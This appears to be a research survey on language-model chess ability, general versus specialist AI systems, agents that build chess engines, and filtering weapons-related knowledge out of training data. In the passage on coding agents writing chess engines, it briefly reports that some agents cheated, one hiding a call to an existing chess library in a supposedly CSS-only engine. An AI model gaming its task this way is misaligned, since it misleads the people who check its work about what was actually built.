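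The model was imitating game records rather than playing to win. When Carlini tried the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings the king out on the second move, the model brought its own king out in reply. That is one of the worst moves on the board, but it is what people tend to do in joke games. Carlini also gave the model puzzles preceded by either the moves of the real game or a legal but absurd series of moves that led to the same position. The model did only half as well after the absurd moves. It may have predicted weak play because those moves suggested weak players, or it may have lost track of the pieces.

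### Why newer models played worse

A year later, most language models still played terribly. In *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* (2024), the blogger Dynomight ran 13 of them against Stockfish on its lowest setting and found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played far better than the rest. Dynomight proposed four explanations. Tuning might destroy a skill that large models pick up from text, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct might have trained on more chess games, its architecture might make it better at chess, or different kinds of training data might compete with one another.

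Tuning seems to be part of the answer, but it probably hides the skill more than it destroys it. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was also tuned to follow instructions, so that kind of tuning doesn't always destroy the skill. It differed from chat models in that it continued a text directly instead of answering a message in a conversation. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises later experiments by Dynomight that support this view. GPT-4o, a chat model, played nearly as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct once the prompt included examples and had the model repeat the game's moves before choosing the next one.

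Prompt format matters in smaller ways too. Some open models played much worse if the prompt ended with a stray space, because these models usually attach a space to the word after it. Before GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct appeared, when videos of ChatGPT making illegal moves were popular, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT played at around 1000 Elo with a suitable prompt.

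The evidence on training data is weaker. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-4's training data included a collection of chess games by players rated above 1800, and people have guessed that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had something similar. If so, the games may explain why OpenAI's models had any chess skill to elicit, but not why GPT-4 played so much worse than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the less capable model overall. None of these experiments trained two otherwise identical broad models on different amounts of chess, which would be needed to settle how much the share of chess matters. They also didn't test whether different kinds of data compete, which is the interference described in the previous section. Architecture is the least likely explanation, given how well plain transformers play when they train only on chess.

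Most likely, game records made the chess skill possible, and the conversational format kept most people from seeing it. This makes it harder to tell which skills a broad model lacks, since a low chess score may only mean that nobody has prompted the model in the right way.

### LLM Chess

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, tested more than 50 models in a format closer to an office assistant's work than to a game record. For every move, the model starts a new conversation with no memory of the game. It can ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It loses if it hasn't moved after ten exchanges or fails three times in a row to give a valid reply.

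Each model first played 30 games as Black against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Saplin had earlier tried the same idea on a web page, where the models never won, so draws became the measure of success. By the time of the paper, the results differed sharply between ordinary models and reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

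| | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against the random player | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Games lost by breaking the protocol | 24.4% | 71.9% |

Only o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, won all 30 games, and only at medium effort (users can choose how much reasoning some models do). GPT-4o drew 90% of its games, which lasted 195 half-moves on average, close to the limit of 200.

The best reasoning models then played Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. Its lowest level corresponds to about 250 Elo on Chess.com, and each further level adds 125. Kolasani and colleagues gave each model the rating at which its expected total score equaled its actual total. o3 at low effort got a rating of 758, slightly above the average Chess.com player. A player with that rating should score about 95% against level 1, 51% against level 5 and 3% against level 10.

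The format again had a large effect. A smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, scored 73% against the random player in the standard set-up and 97% when the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves. Without the option to list legal moves, xAI's Grok 3 Mini fell from 62% to 37%, but o4-mini did somewhat better. With 30 games per setting, the smaller differences could be chance, but the larger ones probably aren't.

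Two other results suggest that much of the models' chess performance comes from reasoning. More reasoning effort raised scores against the random player by up to 20 points, and chess performance correlated moderately with performance on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming.

### Epoch's chess puzzles

A full game tests a model's chess judgement together with its ability to sustain play over many moves and follow the protocol. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) largely removes the last two demands by giving the model one position as a line of text and having it submit one move. The benchmark has 100 positions, each with a single best move.

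Epoch generated new positions so that no model could have seen them. A program played the first six moves of each game at random, and weakened copies of Stockfish continued from there. Full-strength Stockfish then searched the game for positions where only one move was good and the player had missed it. Epoch threw out positions where that move simply captured an undefended piece or took a piece with a less valuable one. This produced about one usable puzzle for every five games.

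When Epoch published the benchmark in December 2025, the best score by a leading model was below 40%. Five human players later tried 20 puzzles each.

| Rating | Puzzles solved | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |
| 2000 (online) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |

With only twenty puzzles, a score of 75% could reflect a true success rate anywhere from roughly 55% to 90%. The noise is visible in the table, where the player rated 2265 scored lower than the one rated 2035. Models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on this sample than on the full set, so the sample was also harder. Still, strong club players were well ahead of every model in December 2025.

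Epoch released version 2 on 14 October 2026 and reran every model it could. The new scores were broadly similar to the version 1 scores but not exactly comparable, so Epoch took the old ones down. Version 2 mostly fixes how answers are handled. Under version 1, several configurations of Claude, Anthropic's model, often used up their token budget without submitting a move. Version 2 prompts a model to continue and, as a last step, makes it answer. The 40% figure predates most of the models discussed below and shouldn't be used to represent their performance.

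Choosing moves is also only one part of knowing chess. *CHESSQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) has 3,500 questions in five groups: the rules, common tactical patterns, short calculations, judging a position, and picking the most relevant comment on it. The models tested had persistent weaknesses in all five, so they had trouble understanding chess as well as choosing moves.

### The same player in different pools

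In August 2025, Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle launched Game Arena, where language models play one another. The models received only text and had no tools. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, every pair of models would play more than a hundred games, though Chessdom quotes the organisers as having run more than 40 per pairing. OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition.

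o3's rating varies widely between pools of players. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had 13 language models play over 800 games, mostly against each other, and rated them with Glicko, a system related to Elo that also tracks each rating's uncertainty. A public ranking, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, ties its numbers to chess programs of known strength on Lichess, including Maia-1100, a neural network trained to play like an amateur.

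| Player | LLM Chess | ChessArena | Lichess-based ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | – | 1524 | 400 |
| Maia-1100 | – | 2220 | 1628 |
| o3 | 758 (low effort) | 1948 | 1334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1511 | – | 2178 (high effort) |

A rating of 1500 means hopeless play in ChessArena and decent amateur play in the ranking based on Lichess. No fixed number of points converts one scale to the other, because Maia-1100 is 696 points above the random mover in ChessArena and 1,228 points above it in the Lichess-based ranking. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists another rating for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's leading model of early 2026, of 1869 on the AI Chess Leaderboard. The LLM Chess figure of 1511 also comes from Doroshenko.

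*LLM Chess* warns against comparing Elo ratings from different pools. In the table, one model's rating of 1800 from 2023 and another's 758 from 2025 come from different pools, so comparing them is very weak evidence of which model plays better.

### Models of late 2026

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash topped the chess leaderboard in Game Arena's February 2026 update. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, calls this a significant improvement over the previous Gemini generation and notes that the models' written reasoning refers to ideas such as pawn structure and king safety.

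The ranking based on Lichess is more useful for comparing old models with new ones, because its pool includes both GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and models released in November 2026. These are its ratings for some of OpenAI's models.

| Model and effort | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
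| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 |
| GPT-5.1, high | November 2025 | 1430 | 1277 to 1582 | 39 |
| GPT-5.2, high | December 2025 | 1072 | 882 to 1261 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4, high | March 2026 | 1148 | 956 to 1339 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5, high | April 2026 | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |

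No model released before November 2025 has a higher rating than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which still leads the models that don't reason before answering. GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off reaches only 645. By mid-November 2026, twelve models had passed GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, eight of them Google's. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the highest rating, 2243, but that is based on 13 games and has an interval of 2038 to 2449. Several other late-2026 ratings are based on fewer than ten games and could move by hundreds of points.

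GPT-5.5 is the odder case because it came out after GPT-5.1 and is presumably the better model overall, yet the Elo formula predicts that GPT-5.1 would take more than 99% of the points between them. GPT-5.5's rating is about level with that of a player who moves at random. Its highest effort setting hardly helped, reaching 501 over 55 games. It isn't clear from the ratings whether OpenAI changed the training data, the model handles this prompt badly, or something else is responsible. Three months later, GPT-5.6 Sol was back at 1587.

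Some other models' ratings depended heavily on reasoning effort. Gemini 3 Flash is rated 649 at low effort and 1866 at medium, and Gemini 3 Pro is rated 623 at medium and 1963 at high. The weights are presumably the same at every setting, so these models had already learned what they know about chess but could use it only when they reasoned longer about the position.

### Training a model for chess

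Liu and colleagues also tried to train chess skill into Qwen3-8B, a small open model with about 8 billion weights. They first tuned it on conversations about chess and games from ChessArena, then used reinforcement learning with rewards based on Stockfish's scores for its moves. Its rating in their pool rose from 1335 to 1612 after the tuning and to 1776 after the reinforcement learning. The overall gain would raise its expected score against the random mover from about 25% of the points to about 81%.

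The trained model remained a weak player. Given a list of legal moves, it chose one of Stockfish's top three 40% of the time, up from 13%. Without a list, it did so 20% of the time, compared with 78% for Maia-1100. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model still relies partly on memorised patterns.

Liu and colleagues checked whether chess training weakened the model's other abilities, which Junkin and Nathanson had not done. The chess-trained model improved on LiveCodeBench, competition mathematics and a set of logic puzzles, and did about as well as before on other benchmarks. Saplin had remarked that language models fine-tuned for chess can't be good chat models, but that was too pessimistic, at least on these tests. Some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning in general, which gives a model practice at reasoning on any subject. But Liu and colleagues report that adding chess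 data to the reinforcement learning stage helped with coding, so chess itself apparently contributed. A small model has a lot of room to improve, and a leading model might gain less or lose some of its other abilities.

### Does chess follow the data or general reasoning?

If chess skill depends on the training data, a developer could raise or lower it by changing the training mix, and perhaps do the same with other skills one at a time. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and the trained Qwen model fit this idea, and Google's models might as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, is rated 345 in the Lichess-based ranking, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 1963 five months later. Google had just launched a public chess contest and might well have added chess to its training, though longer reasoning could account for much of the jump.

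Alternatively, chess skill may improve with general reasoning and merely lag behind coding and mathematics. The gap between reasoning models and the rest in LLM Chess supports this, as do the gains from extra effort and the higher ratings of most late-2026 models. The Qwen result offers some support for both views. Training on chess improved chess, but it also improved coding and logic, as one would expect if these skills rely on many of the same mechanisms. In that case, the developer hasn't set the level of one skill independently of the others.

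The newest ratings favour reasoning as the explanation of the general rise. Every model that has overtaken GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is a reasoning model. But reasoning does not explain the scatter around that rise. Five OpenAI models released within eight months, all running at high effort, range from 378 to 1587, and the intervals are far too narrow for chance to produce that spread. Chess is clearly not locked to the rest of a model's capability profile, at least not as tightly as the general capability factor might lead one to expect. (Epoch's puzzles are one of the 59 benchmarks in Epoch AI's capability index, so a little of the skew disappears into the very measure of general ability.)

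None of these skews is evidence of fine control. People discovered GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's chess ability by accident, and GPT-5.5's weakness at chess looks accidental too. The only deliberate attempt that measured other skills moved several of them together, and its model played well below the level of Maia-1100. No one has shown a language model of middling general ability that plays like a grandmaster. After three years, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is still the closest, and it plays about as well as a decent amateur.

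## Where general-purpose models overtake specialists and where they do not

General-purpose models have overtaken more specialised systems at programming, olympiad mathematics and the analysis of financial text, but they remain far behind specialists at chess and at predicting protein structures. No language model comes close to Stockfish at chess, so Stockfish is the better choice for anyone who only wants good moves. If specialists led at every skill, developers could choose skills by building a specialist for each one instead of a broad model.

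### The case for specialisation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, expect specialist models to keep their lead. They want AI researchers to stop aiming for artificial general intelligence and instead build systems that can quickly learn to beat humans at any useful task.

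They consider humans specialists too, adapted by evolution to a small range of problems. On their account, Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him.

They mainly argue that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its problem, and they cite a mathematical result called the No Free Lunch theorem. They add that every system has limited energy and computing power, so each extra task leaves less for the others, and that training on one task can interfere with another. AlphaFold is their model example of a specialist. They doubt that a system that had to fold both proteins and laundry could match a specialist at either task.

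Specialists don't have to contain much hand-built knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues accept Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on knowledge of the subject. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but they think the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. SimpleFold, which has a generic design and is trained only on proteins, roughly fits this description.

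### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

David Wolpert and William Macready published the theorem in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search for good options by trying them one at a time. Take a finite set of options and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function f that gives every option a score. An algorithm tries m different options and may use the scores it has seen so far to choose the next one. Call the resulting list of scores d. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any list d,

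Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over every possible function f. If all functions are equally likely, every algorithm therefore has the same chance of seeing any given list of scores, and no algorithm does better than another on average.

Suppose each of four closed boxes either holds a coin or is empty, which gives 16 possible arrangements. Someone who opens two boxes will find at least one coin in 12 of the 16, whichever boxes they choose and even if what they find in the first influences their choice of the second.

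Now suppose the two coins are always in neighbouring boxes, which leaves only three arrangements. Opening the two middle boxes finds a coin in all three, while opening the two on the left finds one in only two of them. One strategy is now better than another because the problems have something in common.

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that no algorithm has an advantage on a limited collection of problems if and only if shuffling the options of any problem in the collection always produces another problem in the collection. The coin example fails this condition because shuffling the boxes can separate the pair.

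The no-free-lunch theorem applies to performance averaged over all possible functions, and real tasks are almost certainly not typical of those functions. Nearly all possible functions are patternless, so the scores an algorithm has seen can't be used to predict the ones it hasn't. Computer programs, proofs and proteins, however, are full of patterns, some of which recur across subjects. The theorem also doesn't favour narrow systems over broad ones, since a chess algorithm averaged over all functions does no better than a general one. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that good performance requires assumptions that fit the problem, but one set of assumptions can fit many problems, as AlphaZero's learning method did for three different games. The theorem therefore rules out an algorithm that is best at every conceivable task, but not a model that beats the specialists at every task people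 care about.

### Finite resources and shared work

The argument from limited resources is stronger because it applies to real systems. Goldfeder and colleagues imagine spreading a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, so that each task's share falls to zero. With a finite number of tasks, the effect depends on how much work the tasks have in common.

Suppose each of 1,000 tasks takes 100 units of training, and 90 of those units are the same for every task. Training a separate specialist for each task would take 100,000 units. One broad model would learn the shared part only once, so it would take 90 + 1,000 × 10 = 10,090 units, about a tenth as much. If the tasks had no training in common, the broad model would also take 100,000 units.

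Even with all that sharing, a specialist is the better choice for someone who wants only one of the tasks, because it costs 100 units instead of 10,090. The broad model is worth building when its developer can spread the cost over many uses. Its budget may then be much larger than anyone would spend on a specialist, which makes it harder to tell whether a good result came from the model's breadth or its budget.

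Goldfeder and colleagues weaken their prediction by allowing that a broad system could match a protein specialist if it specialised internally, for example by sending each query to the part of the network best suited to it. Many large language models already route text this way. If a general model did beat the protein specialists, a defender of the prediction could always reply that it had specialised internally.

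### General and universal intelligence

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence, a term from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, means acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis argued that the brain is general in a weaker sense, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

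Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. People have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

Hassabis has the stronger argument about the theorem, which counts only against the possibility of universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a system with limited memory can't do everything that unlimited memory would allow. But neither position settles whether a finite model trained on broad text will beat a finite specialist at a task such as programming, because the answer varies by task.

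### Programming, mathematics and finance

OpenAI came close to a direct test in programming. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, it trained its general reasoning model o1 further on programming and added hand-designed strategies for the contest. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote thousands of candidate programs per problem, and a hand-made procedure chose which to submit. It scored 213 points under contest rules, around the middle of the human field, according to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

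OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without the hand-made strategies. It scored about 396, enough for a gold medal. o3 had learned to do some of the checking by itself, sometimes writing a slow, simple program and comparing its output with that of the fast one. With a looser limit on submissions, o1-ioi would also have won gold, with about 362 points. Because o1-ioi was a tuned general model rather than a specialist like Stockfish, the comparison mainly shows that hand-made strategies lost their value once the underlying model improved.

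Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, but some solutions took up to three days.

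A year later, DeepMind's general-purpose Gemini, using an advanced version of its Deep Think mode, solved five of the six problems in the 2025 contest and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. DeepMind did help it with this kind of task by giving it a collection of good solutions and some tips on olympiad problems.

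In an older example from finance, Bloomberg in 2023 built BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights, and drew about half of its training text from financial sources. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared its published results with those of OpenAI's general models. On a test of multi-step calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% of the answers right and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names in financial documents. GPT-4 was probably much larger and more expensive, so the result is weak evidence about how the two kinds of model would compare on equal budgets, though few buyers compare them that way.

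### Protein structure

General models do very badly at protein structure when they have to write out the answer themselves. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, without tools, for the position of the central carbon atom in every residue. On 180 proteins of at most 300 residues, the four models' average TM-scores ranged from 0.147 to 0.224, where 1 is a perfect match. A random walk, which places each atom in a random direction from the last, scored between 0.138 and 0.149, so the weakest model did no better than chance.

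The researchers drew those 180 proteins from three test sets, 60 from each. On the full sets, they tested dedicated predictors and Calpha, their own attempt to make a general model fold proteins. The scores are average TM-scores.

| System | FoldBench (334 chains) | CASP16 (155 domains) | Early 2025 structures (200 chains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDDE with an alignment | 0.938 | 0.872 | 0.958 |
| ESMFold | 0.869 | 0.762 | 0.905 |
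| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | 0.842 | 0.704 | 0.938 |
| Calpha | 0.808 | 0.635 | 0.900 |
| OpenDDE without an alignment | 0.438 | 0.368 | 0.370 |

OpenDDE, like AlphaFold 3, handles DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins. It loses more than half its score without the alignment of related sequences. The last column shows the easiest test, since copying the nearest structure from the training data scores 0.844.

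Calpha is a general model with specialist parts attached. The general model is Qwen3.5-9B, which has about 9 billion weights. ESM2, a protein language model, describes each residue, and Qwen reads those descriptions in an ordinary chat. When a user asks for a structure, Qwen writes a special marker that starts SimpleFold, the structure predictor. SimpleFold gets its information about the protein only from Qwen's internal states.

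Going through the general model didn't improve the predictions. When Liu and colleagues connected ESM2 directly to SimpleFold, the scores were 0.822, 0.682 and 0.917, all higher than Calpha's. The direct version also differed in which weights they trained and for how long, so Qwen may not explain the whole gap. Most of the gap came from long proteins. Among the 34 CASP16 domains of 300 to 600 residues, Calpha beat the direct version on one.

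Qwen also got worse at other tasks after the protein training. Its accuracy on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 70.3%. The new training could have interfered with what the model had already learned, which isn't very surprising since protein tasks made up three quarters of the language part of the training.

In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) got a general model closer to the specialists. They froze the weights of Qwen3-8B and trained about 700 million additional ones, again using a protein model to describe each residue. A single simple layer then converts Qwen's internal states into positions. RumiFold scored 0.840 on FoldBench, against 0.832 for a version of SimpleFold with 700 million weights. SimpleFold did better on two older benchmarks, and RumiFold's score is still about a tenth below OpenDDE's score with an alignment on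 the same 334 chains.

RumiFold also provides some evidence that reading and protein folding rely on shared parts of the network. It folded proteins better when it started from Qwen's trained weights than from shuffled or random ones. The parts that track which residues touch overlap with the parts that matched repeated words in the original Qwen. Training on folding also helped RumiFold predict what proteins do, where it scored 0.683 out of 1 and a matched model without the folding stage scored 0.638.

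General models can do much better when the answer is a string of letters. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave models the start of little-studied bacterial and archaeal proteins and asked for the next amino acid, then repeated the test with the same letters shuffled. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones, a gap of 45 points. The gap was 32.5 points for ProGen3-3B, the best open protein language model, and below 3 points for the GPT and Gemini models tested.

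Tu infers that Anthropic trained its recent models on large numbers of protein sequences. The evidence is fairly good, though indirect. The proteins come from 167 families with at most three papers each, so the models can't have learned much about them from articles, and Claude does better on families with more known sequences, as protein language models do. If Tu is right, a general model overtook the specialists because its developer trained it on the kind of data they use. But Tu tested only how well the models guess the next letter of a protein, not how well they predict its shape.

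*General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) reports that leading general models also identify the functional regions of proteins well above chance, but it does not compare the models with specialised tools.

Specialists still dominate structure prediction itself. At CASP17, held in Rome in late 2026, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, according to a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Mao and Yang, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). The news came from the supercomputing centre, which was part of the winning team. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best of their structures. Developers are also still building new specialists. In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub released ESMFold2, which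 relies on a protein language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences (Biohub, 2026).

### The end of the AlphaFold team

In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, some members left the company, including John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2 and announced in June that he was going to Anthropic. Others moved to different projects at Google or to Isomorphic Labs, the drug company DeepMind launched to build on AlphaFold. A DeepMind spokesperson said many of these moves happened more than a year earlier. The public database and prediction server are still running.

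The test scores above show that general models have not made AlphaFold obsolete. The researchers whom Scientific American interviewed said the team stopped because it had finished. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said DeepMind had chosen a problem on which it could clearly show whether it had succeeded. Debora Marks, whose group developed some of the methods AlphaFold built on, said she would have done the same: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?"

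Money may also have mattered. AlphaFold brought Google prestige but little direct revenue, and Hassabis's decision to give it away reportedly caused friction inside the company. For such reasons, a company might stop funding a specialist model that is still the best at its task.

"Done" also applies only to the task DeepMind set itself. Moult said that predicting how proteins change shape, or how other molecules bind to them, is far from solved. He doubted the break-up would slow that work, because independent groups have built their own versions of AlphaFold 3.

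### What separates the cases

The table roughly compares the tasks. The leader in each row is the kind of system that did better in the tests described so far.

| Task | Leader | Examples in ordinary text | Steps shared with other tasks | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | General | Very many | Many | Text |
| Olympiad mathematics | General | Many | Many | Text |
| Financial questions | General | Many | Many | Text |
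| Next amino acid | General, in one model family | Few, unless developers add databases | Few | One letter |
| Protein structure | Specialist | Few | Few | Coordinates |
| Chess | Specialist | Many game records | Some | One move |

Plentiful examples in text clearly help general-purpose models, but they can't fully explain where these models overtake specialists. The web is full of chess games, and language models still play far worse than engines. Reasoning steps shared between fields probably matter as much. A model that learns to split a problem into cases, check an intermediate result and notice a contradiction can use all of these skills in both programming and mathematics, but they help little in working out the relative positions of two carbon atoms.

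The answer format makes it hard for chat models to predict protein structure. A model that writes out coordinates has to get thousands of digits right in sequence, and a small early error can displace the rest of the chain. RumiFold avoids this problem by reading positions directly from the model's internal states. But most of its improvement over chat models can't be credited to the format alone, because it also trained on about 1.6 million structures.

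For chess, I'd guess that the cost of each step explains most of the gap.

A language model with 8 billion weights uses nearly all of them for every word it writes. Stockfish's 2020 network needed fewer than 20,000 additions and multiplications to score a position, so it could score about 400,000 positions with the computation the language model uses to write one word. This makes a general model poorly suited to chess, where a program benefits from examining enormous numbers of positions. In mathematics, by contrast, a few thousand words of careful reasoning can be enough to find a proof.

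### Specialists as tools

A general model doesn't need a skill if it can use a program that has it. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a structure predictor followed by a protein sequence. The software around the model runs the program and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues writing. A chat model that folds proteins no better than chance could therefore return structures as good as OpenDDE's, if it picks the right program and copies the sequence correctly.

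Tool use has limits. Liu and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model's reasoning can affect the prediction only through the inputs the specialist program accepts. If a biologist mentions that a protein changes shape in acid, but the program has no input for acidity, that information can't affect the prediction. Lu and colleagues add that the general-purpose model gets back only a text summary, which leaves out much of what the program computed. They also note that calling AlphaFold 3 doesn't teach a model to predict how proteins fold.

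For someone who wants to know what an AI product can do, though, it may not matter whether the skill is in the model or in a tool it uses. A language model that can't play chess but can download and run Stockfish is part of a system that plays superhuman chess. The model's own chess score, while accurate for the model, would greatly understate how well the system plays.

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, would go further and count a large enough collection of specialised modules as a general intelligence, arguing that human expertise is itself narrow and brittle. Experienced surgeons, for example, have little advantage on exercises designed to resemble surgery. Even if one rejects that definition, such a collection would have a broad range of skills, each from a part that someone could remove. Developers could therefore choose its skills more freely than they can with a single network,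 at least until the system can build a missing part for itself.

### Agents that build chess engines

In 2026 language models began to do this for chess. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write chess engines. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and react to the results. The human supervisor could install software, report errors or say "improve the Elo", but gave no advice about chess or algorithms.

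Between February and April 2026 the agents produced 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages, including LaTeX, which is designed for typesetting. The strongest, written in Java by Claude Code, was rated about 2096, give or take 132 points, based on games against engines with known ratings on the CCRL list. The median rating was between 1400 and 1700, and only Java and Rust engines passed 1900. In the common languages, an engine typically cost about $40 in model use.

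The agents tested their engines against Stockfish without being told to, but they played too few games, too fast, and overestimated the engines by 200 to 1,100 Elo points. That led some agents to stop too early. When Acher and Jézéquel restarted work on one C engine with two properly rated opponents to test against, its rating rose from 1415 to 1798 for about $30, though they tried this only once. A few engines also involved cheating. One that was supposed to use only CSS, a language for styling web pages, relied on a hidden call to an existing chess library.

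A hobbyist's engine reached a much higher level. In *Sable 1.6*, a post on a chess programming forum, Hogarth (2026) described building it with Claude in about a week. Claude wrote the code, and Hogarth ran the training on his home computer. The engine uses alpha-beta search and a small, Stockfish-like network with about 394,000 weights. They trained the network over four rounds of self-play. In each round, the previous network scored the positions used to train the next one.

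Hogarth estimated Sable's strength at about 3200 on the CCRL scale, from 640 games against four rated engines. Another forum member ran a separate tournament in which Sable came out at 3356, but that scale put Stockfish 18 about 150 points too high, so the corrected figure is also roughly 3200. Neither figure is an official rating. If they are right, Sable should score about 7% of the points against Stockfish 18 under the Elo formula, and it would almost certainly beat any human or any language model playing unaided.

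Claude's share of this work is debatable. Hogarth said later in the thread that Claude had suggested most of the technical choices, including the search methods and the type of network, while he set goals, ran the tests and threw out changes that didn't help. Another member complained that AI mixes stolen code. Hogarth says no code came from another engine, though the ideas are all standard and chess programmers have discussed them publicly for years.

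A chess engine is about the easiest specialist an agent could be asked to build, because chess has exact rules, unlimited free practice games and decades of published advice. This limits how far the result generalises. An agent building its own AlphaFold could download the Protein Data Bank and the existing open models. But for a skill with no archive and no automatic score, it would have no training data and no way to tell whether its specialist was any good.

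## Leaving a skill out of a language model

Developers who worry about misuse often want a model that is good at nearly everything except one thing. Specialist systems don't show whether this is possible, but since 2025 several groups have tested it directly by training language models on text with one subject removed.

To leave a skill out of a language model, some researchers intervene during training, because it is hard to remove knowledge from a finished model. Developers can train a model to refuse questions about a subject, but the knowledge stays in its weights. *Unlearning* methods adjust the weights to disrupt that knowledge, but a little more training on the subject usually restores it.

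### How data filtering works

The basic method, data filtering, has four steps:

1. Researchers choose what to remove and a test for it. Most use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous skill they have in mind.
2. A program sorts the training text into what to keep and what to drop. It may look for keywords, or it may be a small neural network trained on labelled examples.
3. The researchers train a new model from random weights on the remaining text. They usually add other text so that it trains for as long as an unfiltered twin.
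4. They compare the twins on the target and on everything else. A filter that ruined the whole model would also remove the target, so the second comparison matters as much as the first.

The sorting program can miss documents on the target subject and remove harmless ones. Its *recall* is the share of target documents it catches, and its *precision* is the share of removed documents that are on the target subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports 98% recall and 44% precision for one biology filter. In a collection of a million documents, 10,000 of them on the target subject, a filter with those rates would catch 9,800 target documents, miss 200, and remove about 12,500 harmless ones. A stricter filter catches more target documents but also removes more harmless text.

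### Filtering out knowledge related to weapons

The largest public experiment comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They aimed to leave out the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

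A language model first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than nine in ten training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look, so a small neural network checked only the rest and picked out which to drop. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation that training did. The strictest version skipped the second check and dropped everything the list had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

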